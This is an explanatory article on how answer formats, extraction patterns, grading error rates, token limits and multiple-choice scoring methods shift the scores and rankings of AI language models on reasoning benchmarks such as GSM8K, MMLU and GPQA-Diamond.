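# How answer formats and grading rules change the ranking of AI models on reasoning tests

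## How a written answer becomes a score and a rank

A reasoning test for AI language models is a fixed list of questions in mathematics, science, logic or a similar subject. Each question has a reference answer, which the test's makers consider correct. Companies, academic researchers and government institutes give the questions to different models and rank the models by the share they answer correctly. People often cite these rankings as evidence that one model reasons better than another. AI laboratories and governments also use the scores to help decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards or further review.

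A model's response to a question is text, sometimes pages of it. The grader is the procedure that finds the answer in that text and decides whether it is right. Its rules can change the score a great deal. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) applied three different rules for finding the final answer to the same stored responses from one model on GSM8K, a test of school math word problems, and got accuracies of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. A re-scoring of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of openly released models, showed that rankings can change too.

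### One question, from prompt to table

Here is a made-up question. A box holds three red balls and seven blue ones. Someone takes out a red ball and keeps it. What is the probability that the next ball drawn at random is blue? Nine balls remain and seven are blue, so the reference answer is 7/9.

A harness, the software that runs the test, sends this question to the model with instructions on how to answer. These instructions vary even for the same test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, listed the prompts that four harnesses use for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. In two of them, the model is told to end with a line consisting of "Answer:" and a letter. In another, it is told to give the matching option, but not where to put it. In the fourth, it is told only to think step by step. On mathematics tests, models are often told to put the final answer inside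 `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around an expression.

The model then writes its working. Suppose it ends with "Nine balls remain and seven are blue, so the probability is 7/9, or roughly 0.778." The harness passes the text to an extractor, a rule or program that picks out the final answer. Many extractors are search patterns. The sample pattern in *Filters*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source harness lm-evaluation-harness, matches the words "The answer is" and extracts the digits, full stops and commas that follow. Given "The answer is 7/9", it returns 7 because it doesn't match slashes. This limitation doesn't matter on a test where every answer is a whole number.

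Other extractors try several places in turn. The one in *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) looks first for the last boxed expression, then for a phrase such as "the answer is", then for a short restatement that the model has to write from its own reasoning, and finally for the last number in the response. On the ball question, the last-number rule alone would return 0.778, because the model added a decimal after its fraction. Boxed fractions nest braces inside braces, and a search pattern with a fixed depth "silently returns nothing" on some of them, according to *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026).

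A response usually counts as incorrect if the extractor finds no answer in it. Inspect, the harness of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records the reason when a required pattern is absent, but still marks the response incorrect and adds zero to the average, according to AISI's *Standard Scorers*. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) also counts extraction failures as incorrect, though it keeps them in a separate category from wrong answers.

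The next step is clean-up, which removes differences that carry no meaning. The settings in lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics* include options to ignore capitalization, punctuation, commas and dollar signs. Harness makers must also decide how to treat signs that do carry meaning. Inspect's numeric matching strips currency symbols but keeps the percent sign, because 60% could mean 60 or 0.6. A response of "60%" therefore fails against a reference answer of 60 unless the test's author lists both forms, as AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* explains.

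The grader can now compare the cleaned answer with the reference answer. Exact match accepts the answer only if the two texts are identical. An equivalence check accepts any form with the same value or meaning, so 14/18 would be accepted if the reference answer were 7/9. A judge model is a second language model that is given the question, the reference answer and the response, and labels the response correct or incorrect. Some graders combine these methods. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), a text rule grades mathematics answers first, and the model GPT-5.2 then checks only the responses that the rule did not accept.

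In the simplest scheme, a correct answer earns a mark of 1 and an incorrect answer earns 0. The last step in the sequence described in lm-evaluation-harness's *Concepts & Architecture* combines the marks into one number, normally their average. A model with 150 of 198 answers marked correct scores 75.8%, and its rank depends on how many models scored higher.

### Which rules accept 7/9

Suppose four models all solve the ball question but end their responses differently. In the table, each ending counts as the whole response, and the reference answer is the text "7/9".

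| Rule | `7/9` | `0.778` | "The answer is 7/9." | `\boxed{\frac{7}{9}}` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the whole response | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Reference text appears anywhere in the response | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Digits after "The answer is", then exact match | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Last boxed expression, then equivalence check | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
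| Several extractors in turn, then equivalence check with a tolerance of 0.01% | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| The same, with a tolerance of 0.1% | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The four endings follow from the same mathematics, but depending on the grading rule, anywhere from none to all of them are marked correct. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* allows decimals a tolerance of 0.01%, so 0.778 fails because it differs from 7/9 by about 0.03%, while 0.7778 would pass.

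Rejecting 0.778 is correct if the question asked for an exact value, but it is a grading error if the question asked for three decimal places. The judge prompt for one of the tests in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the paper on the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, allows an approximation only where the question or the reference answer permits one. It also instructs the judge to accept equivalent fractions and not to require a boxed answer.

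A generous rule can also accept wrong answers. The rule that looks for "7/9" anywhere in the text would accept 17/9, which contains the same three characters. A rule that rounded the reference answer to as many decimals as the response gives would accept 0.8, even from a model that had wrongly arrived at 4/5.

### Two error rates and one formula

A grader can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate, *m*, is the share of correct answers it marks wrong, and its false acceptance rate, *w*, is the share of wrong answers it marks correct. Both rates describe the grader as a whole. For example, if the extractor loses 5% of correct answers and the comparison rejects 4% of the rest, the miss rate is 8.8%.

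Now let *a* be a model's true accuracy, the share of questions it really answers correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, a model with *a* = 80% gets 800 right and 200 wrong. A grader with *m* = 10% and *w* = 5% gives a mark to 720 of the 800 correct answers and to 10 of the 200 wrong ones. The observed score is 730 out of 1,000, or 73%. In general, the score *s* that one should expect is

*s* = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*w* = *w* + *a*(1 − *m* − *w*).

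Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the same formula for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, where they call 1 − *m* sensitivity and 1 − *w* specificity. The formula holds for any grader that marks each answer 0 or 1.

A grader can miss only correct answers and falsely accept only wrong ones, so a faulty grader tends to raise a weak model's score and lower a strong one's. By the formula, the two kinds of error cancel when *a* = *w*/(*m* + *w*). In Lee and colleagues' example, with *w* = 30% and *m* = 10%, the score is too high for any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for any model above it. On a very hard test, where most answers are wrong, even a small false acceptance rate can account for a good part of the score. On an easy test, misses cause most of the error, and with *w* = 0 no model can be expected to score above 1 − *m*.

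Grading in stages affects the two rates differently. If a second stage re-reads only the responses that the first stage failed to confirm, it can accept correct answers that the first stage missed, which lowers *m*. It cannot correct wrong answers that the first stage accepted, so *w* can rise or stay the same but cannot fall. Inspect offers a staged grader of this type, and AISI requires that the cheaper early stages produce no false positives.

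### When the order survives and when it flips

Suppose a grader has the same *m* and the same *w* for two models, A and B. Subtracting one score from the other removes the stand-alone *w* and leaves

*s*(A) − *s*(B) = (*a*(A) − *a*(B)) × (1 − *m* − *w*).

As long as *m* and *w* add up to less than 1, the better model keeps the higher expected score, and the gaps between models all shrink by the same factor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses this factor, known as Youden's *J*, to measure a judge model's quality. At *J* = 0, the scores give no information about which model is better.

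If A and B have true accuracies of 80% and 76%, with *w* = 0 and *m* = 10% for both, their scores are 72% and 68.4%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.6. This is a fairly mild fault, but a smaller gap is harder to tell apart from chance. On a test of 198 questions, one question is worth about half a point.

If the grader misses 10% of A's correct answers but only 2% of B's, A still scores 72%, while B scores 0.76 × 0.98, or 74.5%. B then ranks above A, even though A's true accuracy is 4 points higher. With A's miss rate at 10%, B would rank first at any miss rate below about 5.3%.

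*Hesitation Has a Geometry* reports that the Qwen2.5-Math models box their answers in 97 to 99% of their solutions, so a grader that reads only boxed answers would miss few of their correct ones. It could miss many more from a model that usually ends with a plain sentence. The miss rate then depends on how consistently a model follows the format as well as on the quality of the grader. Someone who wants a model that follows instructions may think the penalty for unboxed answers is fair, but that penalty doesn't measure mathematical ability.

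False acceptances can also change the order, but for strong models the rate has to be higher because they give fewer wrong answers than right ones. B gives only 24 wrong answers in every 100. If the grader makes no errors on A's answers, it has to accept more than one in six of B's wrong answers before B catches up.

In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) gives a general formula in which the observed gap between two groups of responses equals the true gap plus the difference between the groups' net errors. A group's net error is the share of its responses that the grader wrongly marks correct minus the share that it wrongly marks incorrect. Crayton's groups are responses to different prompts, but the same formula applies when the groups are responses from different models. In the flip above, the net error is −8 points for A and −1.5 for B, which turns A's true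 lead of 4 points into a deficit of 2.5.

The usual check on a grader does not catch this. If someone checked an equal number of responses from A and B and pooled the results, the grader in the example would be right on about 95% of them, yet it would still have put the two models in the wrong order. It is also unsafe to assume that the errors cancel. *Sample More, Reflect Less* argues that a grading bug "depresses every method equally" and is therefore invisible in a comparison, which assumes equal error rates. That assumption is plausible for a paper that compares ways of using the same models, but much less plausible for models that different companies have trained to finish their responses in different ways.

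### Comparing whole rankings

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same models agree, using a single number from −1 for an exact reversal to 1 for identical orders. For example, one grader might rank four models A, B, C, D and another might rank them B, A, C, D. The graders agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the rank correlation called Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's version, which uses the squared differences in rank, gives 0.8.

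Neither version takes into account where in the ranking the swap happens. Both figures would be the same if C and D had swapped places and the leader had stayed first, so the rank correlation can be high even when a different model takes first place.

To isolate the effect of a grading rule on a ranking, a researcher can generate the models' responses once, store them, and score the same text under each rule. These stored responses are called frozen outputs. Any difference between the scores then comes only from the grader. Running the models again for each rule would also change the responses, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Verma's three accuracies came from a comparison of frozen outputs. Common harnesses support this method. AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes a command that applies a new scorer or judge model to saved responses, and lm-evaluation-harness can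 run several extractors over one set of outputs and print a separate result for each.

Rescoring frozen outputs can't measure the effect of asking for a boxed answer instead of a sentence, because instructions affect what the model writes. Testing that requires new responses. Rescoring also shows only whether two rules disagree and by how much. Finding out which rule is more accurate requires labeling a sample of responses independently of both rules, and estimating *m* and *w* for each model requires a labeled sample from each one.

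### Why reasoning models made grading matter more

Many older tests were simple to grade. On a multiple-choice question, a harness such as lm-evaluation-harness can compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option and take the most probable as its answer. The model writes no text, so there is nothing to extract. When the model did write an answer, it could be a single letter.

Reasoning models write out long working before answering. This working contains intermediate results, abandoned attempts and restatements, and a search pattern can pick up any of these instead of the final answer. Harnesses and the companies that host models also cap the number of tokens (word fragments) in a response, and a response that hits the cap may stop before it reaches an answer. According to Epoch AI, the openly released reasoning model gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run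 of GPQA-Diamond, even though each answer is one of four letters. A response cut off before its final answer scores zero, just as a reasoning mistake would, so the score alone does not show which occurred.

Smaller grading errors can also change the ranking when models are stronger. Suppose two models truly answer 97% and 95% of questions correctly, and the grader accepts no wrong answers and marks all of the weaker model's correct answers as correct. If it rejects just over 2% of the stronger model's correct answers, the weaker model ranks higher.

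## Finding the final answer in a model's text

Most extractors match patterns of characters, with no grasp of the argument around them, and each kind of pattern fails in its own way.

### What the patterns match and what they miss

The simplest pattern is a fixed phrase such as "The answer is", and the extractor takes whatever follows it. A response that ends "so it must be C" without using the phrase yields no answer. Adding more wordings to the pattern catches more of these endings, but also sentences from the middle of the working, such as "if the answer is B, the block would float".

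Answer markers are safer to search for because they rarely occur in ordinary prose. The worked solutions that come with GSM8K put four hash signs (####) before the final number, and some prompts ask the model to do the same. In mathematics, boxed expressions also serve as markers. Other prompts ask for a field in JSON, a standard format for structured data, such as `"answer": "C"`, and the extractor takes the letter. If the model omits the marker, the extractor usually takes the last number in the response or, on a multiple-choice test, the last capital letter standing alone.

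Verma's three accuracies on GSM8K came from applying three such rules to 1,319 stored responses from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. The last-number rule marked 1,192 correct and the #### rule 1,159. The third rule looked for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, and used the last number only if it found none of these. It marked 720 correct, because in many responses it matched a line of intermediate arithmetic. The last-number rule, the crudest of the three, did best because Qwen3-8B tends to end with its answer. It would do worse on a model that often ends with a check, such as "and 18 is indeed less than 25".

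On multiple-choice tests, the reference answer is a letter, but the model may write out the option instead. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen3-32B boxed the text of its chosen option. One extraction rule found no answer, another returned an answer from the middle of the model's thinking, and a third returned the boxed text, which did not match any letter. The last-letter rule returned "C", a unit of measurement in the option's text.

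Extraction can also fail when a model corrects itself. If a model writes "the answer is B" and later changes its answer to D, a rule that takes the first match returns B. Taking the last match fixes this if the pattern covers the wording of the new answer. It doesn't help with questions about which statement is *not* correct, where the extractor can pick up an option that the model called correct while ruling it out.

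Fallback rules can misread responses when a test has many options. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, lettered A to J. When its phrase patterns fail, its evaluation code takes the last standalone capital from A to J, as *ABCD* (2026) describes. The English word "I" fits that pattern, so a response that ends with "I am not certain" is graded as option I. *ABCD* instead searches for the full text of an option, then takes the last sentence, and picks an answer at random if every step fails. A random pick among ten options is right one time in ten, so this last step gives credit to some responses that would get none if a missing answer were marked wrong.

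How often a model's outputs need the fallback depends on how it writes its answers. In *ABCD*, the first pattern was enough for over 95% of outputs from most models, but only about 70–80% from two DeepSeek models. Any fault in the later patterns would therefore mainly affect those two models.

A language model can also extract the answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) runs five patterns in order, then sends the question and response to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with an instruction to return the letter that the response chose. It uses the patterns' result only if that call gives none. Preferring the model's result is sensible because the first pattern, as printed, captures the first letter after the word "answer", whether upper or lower case. On "The answer is B", it would return the "i" of "is". Unlike a judge model, the extracting model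 only identifies the response's choice, and a separate step checks whether that choice is correct.

### Responses that stop too soon

A pattern cannot find the final answer if the response reaches its length limit before the model writes one. Verma varied this limit and kept the model, questions, prompts and extractor fixed. With a limit of 8 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K, and every response hit the limit. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%, and 0.2% of responses hit the limit.

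Intermediate token limits are more plausible for GSM8K than a limit of 8, which nobody would use. At 256 tokens, the score was 51.55% and 59.2% of responses were incomplete. At 512, the score was 92.04% and 3% of responses were incomplete. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only seven of the 1,319 final answers and corrected none of the wrong ones.

The right token limit also depends on how much a model writes. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode and allowed 256 tokens in total, the model used all of them for thinking, and accuracy was 8.4%. A tight limit shared by all models favors those that write less.

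### Five extractors on five models

The study by Jo and colleagues is the most direct test of whether answer extraction changes a ranking. It tested five open reasoning models on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Three were Qwen3 models with 32, 14 and 8 billion parameters, and two were 8-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek, R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen3-8B.

The researchers took two rules from lm-evaluation-harness. Strict-match requires a phrase such as "The answer is", and flexible-extract takes a bracketed letter such as "(C)". They also wrote two broader versions. Answer-is-correct adds wordings like "C is the correct answer", and last-extract takes the last single capital letter from A to D. The fifth rule, instructed-format, adds a prompt instruction to give the answer in a JSON-style field, then searches for that field.

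| Rule on MMLU | Order of the models, best first |
|---|---|
| strict-match | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B, R1-Qwen3-8B, R1-Llama-8B |
| flexible-extract | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, R1-Llama-8B, R1-Qwen3-8B |
| answer-is-correct | Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B, R1-Llama-8B, R1-Qwen3-8B |
| last-extract | Qwen3-14B leads, and R1-Qwen3-8B is ahead of R1-Llama-8B |
| answer regeneration | Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, R1-Qwen3-8B, R1-Llama-8B |

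The Qwen3 models got unimpressive scores with instructed-format, although Qwen's own technical report recommends it, and R1-Llama-8B did especially badly with it. The third row of the table seems to list R1-Qwen3-8B and R1-Llama-8B in the wrong order, because in the paper R1-Qwen3-8B scored 77.6% under answer-is-correct and R1-Llama-8B scored at most 64.8% under any rule.

Jo and colleagues propose a fix called answer regeneration. With its thinking mode off, the model receives the original question and its own full response, followed by the word "Answer:". On a multiple-choice test, the harness then takes the option the model gives the highest probability. On other tests, the model writes a short answer that is easy to extract. The method requires one extra model call per question.

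| Test and rule (scores in %) | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, each model's best rule | 82.1 | 83.8 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 64.8 |
| MMLU, regeneration | 87.1 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 68.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, strict-match | 15.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 10.9 | 6.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, instructed-format | 52.6 | 59.5 | 45.8 | 49.7 | 38.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, last-extract | 66.8 | 63.4 | 62.0 | 45.3 | 42.2 |
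| MMLU-Pro, answer-is-correct | 68.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, regeneration | 77.0 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 66.4 | 43.6 |
| GSM8K, flexible-extract | 33.3 | 33.5 | 19.3 | 85.1 | 69.2 |
| GSM8K, regeneration | 95.0 | 93.8 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 76.0 |

The most extreme reversal is on GSM8K, where R1-Qwen3-8B beats Qwen3-32B by more than 50 points under flexible-extract and trails it by about 4 under regeneration. But the MMLU-Pro rows suggest that the worst reorderings come from the worst rules. The five models ranked in the same order under every rule that scored the top model above 60%. The rules that changed the order missed a large share of the correct answers, which anyone who read the raw responses would have noticed.

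The regenerated order ranks the Qwen3 models by size, which Jo and colleagues count in the method's favor. Larger models in a family do usually score higher, but this is only an expectation, and a grader that happened to favor larger models would also rank them by size.

Their human check is better evidence. They took 300 responses from Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and R1-Llama-8B on which rule-based extraction and regeneration disagreed, and labeled by hand the answer that the model's thinking supported. Regeneration matched these labels far more often than the rules did. Because the sample contains only disagreements, it can't be used to estimate either method's overall error rate or to find cases where both made the same mistake. In a similar check on GSM8K, regeneration was right in 16.3% of the disagreements and the rule in 6.1%, so both were wrong in most of them.

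Regeneration might also change a model's answer, because a model that sees the question again can solve it again, and its new answer sometimes differs from the one it stated. The paper reports a test in which eight different models regenerated the answers. Using Qwen3-32B's responses, even a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 86.3%, close to the 87.1% that Qwen3-32B itself scored, so most of the answers must have been in the text. Scores from R1-Llama-8B's responses ranged from 67.5% to 72.5%, and were highest with the three larger Qwen3 models, which probably supplied some answers of their own. Still, the ranking of the five models being evaluated was the same with seven of the eight regenerating models, and the eighth only swapped Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, by 0.1 points.

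The study also had a 4,096-token limit. The share of responses that ended before the model had finished thinking ranged from 2.8% for Qwen3-32B to 6.8% for R1-Qwen3-8B. Regeneration produces answers for these responses too, which accounts for part of its higher scores. The shares for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B were 2.9% and 6.2%. That difference is larger than the 1.7 points between their regenerated MMLU scores, so a longer limit could change their order. It might not let many more responses finish, though, because Jo and colleagues attribute most of the unfinished ones to models repeating themselves.

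### Does asking for a format make the reasoning worse?

Format rules can cause an extractor to misread a good answer, but they could also make the model reason less well. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) made this concern well known. It reported lower scores on reasoning tasks when models had to answer in formats such as JSON, with larger losses under stricter restrictions. The company .txt, which makes software for structured output, replied that the paper's prompts differed between the free and restricted conditions. It reported that structured answers did at least as well with better prompts.

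Settling such a dispute requires changing how answers are extracted separately from what the model writes. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, sets out a design for this. It scores the original responses under the original rule, rescores them under a common extraction pattern, and then scores responses to a standardized prompt under that same pattern. The first change affects only the extraction, and the second affects only what the model wrote.

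Verma distinguishes between asking for JSON in the prompt, which the model may not follow, and forcing the model to produce it. To force JSON, the software blocks every token that would break the JSON grammar at each step of generation. The experiment used 200 GSM8K questions and five random seeds.

| Accuracy in % | Free text | JSON requested | JSON forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
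| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Requesting the format did little harm, and two of the three models scored higher with it. Some of that rise may come from easier extraction, since a labeled field is easier to find than a number in prose. Forcing the format lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. It also changed the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B was ahead of gpt-oss-20b in the first two columns but 20 points behind in the third, although Verma warns that the forced gpt-oss-20b figure is noisy. The experiment doesn't explain why forcing the format hurt Llama-3.1-8B so much more than the others, and three models are too few to show which effect is typical.

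In the first run of this experiment, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% in free text, which would have made JSON look far better. Verma found that thinking mode was on and that the responses were hitting the length limit.

Some format demands harm reasoning by leaving no room for it. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) compared two prompts on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. One prompt asked for the answer only. The other allowed up to four short steps of reasoning before a last line with #### and the letter. Averaged over four models, accuracy was 57.9% with the first prompt and 89.3% with the second. An alternative parser gave 72.9% and 92.0% on the same outputs, which narrows the gap from 31 points to 19. So extraction seems to explain a good part of the original gap, but most of it remains when the parser changes.

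### Format habits that look like ability

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 open models to finish with "Final answer:" and compared pattern-based scores with labels from a judge model. The judge's labels agreed with those of human labelers 97.5% of the time. On open-ended mathematics, Llama-3 70B broke the format in more than 60% of its responses. Its pattern-based score was 30.4 points too low, with 29 of those points due to failed extraction, and it fell about 13 places in the ranking. Smaller Llama models broke the format less often, so the most capable member of the family was penalized the most on this test.

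Finding the marker doesn't guarantee that an answer will be graded correctly either. On multiple-choice tests, Qwen3-32B lost 23.8 points and fell almost 18 places, but failed extraction accounts for only half a point of that loss. In nearly all the rest, the extractor found text after the marker, but the text did not match the reference answer. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, gives a much smaller example. Gemma-3-27B led Qwen3-32B on MMLU by 80% to 79% when answers were graded using patterns, but Qwen3-32B led by 85% to 80% when humans graded them.

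Misread answers can also make training look more effective than it is. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and the training process rewards some of them, typically those that an automatic grader accepts. If the model often gives correct answers before this training but writes them in a form that the grader doesn't recognize, training can raise the score just by teaching the format.

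In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. They argued that most of the papers reported scores for the untrained models that were well below the official figures or those from standardized evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than a properly evaluated untrained one. The possible causes they list include wrong prompt formats, poor answer parsing, sampling settings and length limits, so answer extraction may not explain the whole gap.

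*Spurious Rewards* reported that even meaningless rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from a starting score of 49%. Rewarding correct answers added 28.8 points, random rewards added 21.4, and rewarding the answer format alone added 16.4. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the same model before this training at 64.3%, using a standard harness and an extractor that handles mathematical notation. Format training raised the original score to about 65%, close to what they measured without it. This is what one would expect if the training mostly taught the model to write answers that the grader could find, though random rewards raised the score about five points higher.

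A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations* objected that a better harness might add 15 points to the trained model too, leaving the gain from training intact. The authors agreed that re-evaluating every model in one setup would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the disputed papers had not released their trained models. They also cited two other papers that reported scores of about 64% for the untrained model. The commenter concluded only that the disputed papers offered too little evidence for confidence. If format was the problem, I expect a better harness to help the trained model less, but only rescoring both models' outputs could show this.

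The standardized results from Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but by only about half as much as *Spurious Rewards* reported for correct rewards. Three other models trained this way scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, a gain of 12 to 15 points over the starting model's 64.3%. For models that started from a DeepSeek model already trained to reason, most of the gains were too small to tell apart from chance.

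Extraction can also create false gaps between languages. MGSM consists of 250 GSM8K questions in English and ten other languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) first scored answers with a widely used extractor that deletes commas and treats a full stop as a decimal point. French uses the two marks the other way round, so the extractor turned "2.000", meaning two thousand, into 2. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. A new extractor alone raised the French score to 90.0%, and also correcting faulty questions and translations raised it to 98.4%. Gemma 3 27B's Bengali score rose from 45.2% to 86.4% with the new extractor alone, mainly because the model often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals.

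The order of the models changed too. On the original French questions, GPT-5 rose from tenth of eleven models under the old extractor to joint sixth under the new one. DeepSeek's two models had been first and second, and the new extractor added nothing to their scores, which suggests they were already writing numbers in a format the old one could parse. But less than a point separates the top five models in the new French ranking, and one question is worth 0.4 points.

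### The case for strict extraction

A strict extractor is sometimes more useful than a forgiving one. Software that passes a model's output to another program fails when the output is malformed, even if the text contains the correct answer. For someone choosing a model for such a product, a strict score is closer to the performance they will get.

Manik and Wang graded Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, under a strict rule and a lenient one that searched the whole response for a likely answer. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 30.3% under the strict rule and 84.9% under the lenient one. On GSM8K, it scored 4.2% and 45.4%, and the strict extractor found no answer in 95.8% of responses. Manik and Wang count the low strict scores as a failure for deployment, but stress that these scores aren't a clean measure of the model's reasoning. The lenient scores aren't either, because searching the whole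 response can credit an answer that the model only considered.

Their length limits weaken the example. The model had 256 tokens on ARC-Challenge and 512 on GSM8K. Its GSM8K responses averaged about 2,000 characters, which is roughly the length of 512 tokens of English, so many answers may be missing because the response was cut off. A product with the same limits would have the same problem, but its developer could fix it by changing one setting.

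Following a format can be largely separate from answering correctly. Verma reports a test of whether models call the right software function with the right arguments. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid JSON every time, but only about 55% of their calls were correct. Forcing Qwen3-8B to produce valid JSON raised its share of valid outputs from 84.5% to 100%, but raised correct calls only from 52% to 57.5%. A single strict score would combine validity and correctness, while reporting them separately lets a developer see whether a model needs a better parser or better answers.

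Strict grading is fair only if the prompt states the format, the model has enough room in its output to reach it, and the product needs that format. The old MGSM extractor failed the last condition because it marked GPT-5 down for writing numbers the way they are written in French.

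## Picking an option or writing the answer

On a multiple-choice test, the harness can compare the model's probabilities for the options, let the model write out its choice, or remove the options and grade a free-form answer. These methods measure different things, even on the same question.

### Three ways to run one question

Suppose the question about the box of balls came with four options: A. 7/10, B. 7/9, C. 3/10, D. 2/9. The harness can end the prompt with "Answer:" and take whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability. This is quick and always produces an answer. But the model can't write out any working, so the score measures only what it can pick immediately, and a model that tends to favor B gets the question right without doing any mathematics.

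If the model writes a response before choosing, the test measures how well it reasons when it can see the options. The model may calculate 7/9, or it may notice that removing a red ball must raise the chance of blue above the starting 7/10 and that only B is higher than that. The second approach is sound but easier than calculating the answer. A model can also pick an option for reasons unrelated to the question, for example because it is longer than the others.

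Without answer options, the model can't eliminate wrong choices, and a guess rarely works. Grading is harder because the grader has to recognize a correct answer in unfamiliar wording. Some questions also stop making sense, such as "Which of the following is true?"

Guessing alone would not change the ranking of models. If a model knows the answer to a share *a* of the questions and guesses among *k* options on the rest, its expected score is *a* + (1 − *a*)/*k*. This is the earlier score formula with no misses and a false acceptance rate of 1/*k*. With four options, every gap between models shrinks by a quarter, and with ten options by a tenth. The order changes only if the options or the scoring method help some models more than others.

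### Three versions of MMLU in 2023

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to three implementations of the test. All three used the same questions, almost the same prompt and five worked examples.

The original MMLU code, from the Berkeley team that created the test, compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM, a test suite from Stanford, required the model to generate the correct letter. The version of lm-evaluation-harness behind the leaderboard compared the probabilities of the full answers, both letter and text. A model that ranked the correct letter above the other three, but whose most likely next word was "Zygote", got a point under the original code but not under HELM.

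| MMLU score in % | Original (letters compared) | HELM (letter generated) | Harness (full answers compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

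Falcon-40B ranked third under both letter-based methods and first when the harness compared full answers. LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points under the full-answer method, while the three weakest models gained between 6 and 10. Scores from the original code and HELM never differed by more than 2.4 points, and their rankings differed only in the order of the bottom three models, which scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

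Volunteers then changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard. The post considers choosing whichever method gives the highest average score, but notes that comparing only four letters may help weak models too much. Companies that sell access to closed models also don't always reveal the probabilities needed for this comparison.

### Rearranging the options

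Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested 11 open models under more than 20 variations, mostly of MMLU. Their baseline scored models by the probabilities they gave to the answer letters, and they changed one thing at a time from there. One variation put the correct answer in the same position on every question. When that position was B, Llama2-7b-chat's score rose from 46.4% to 69.4%, which moved it from tenth place to second.

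The paper is known for that eight-place move, but Llama2-7b moved ten places, from last of the eleven models at 41.8% to first at 66.4%, when the correct answer was always A. No real test would be built like this, so these results are best read as a measure of how strongly each model prefers certain letters. All 11 models preferred some letters over others, though not the same ones.

Changing the scoring method is a more realistic variation. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains the question without the options, and the harness compares how probable each option's text is as a continuation, adjusted for length. Every model scored lower this way. Yi-34b fell from 73.4% to 49.3%, while Llama2-7b lost only one point. Yi-6b dropped from third place to eighth. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.527, which means 42 of the 55 pairs of models kept their order.

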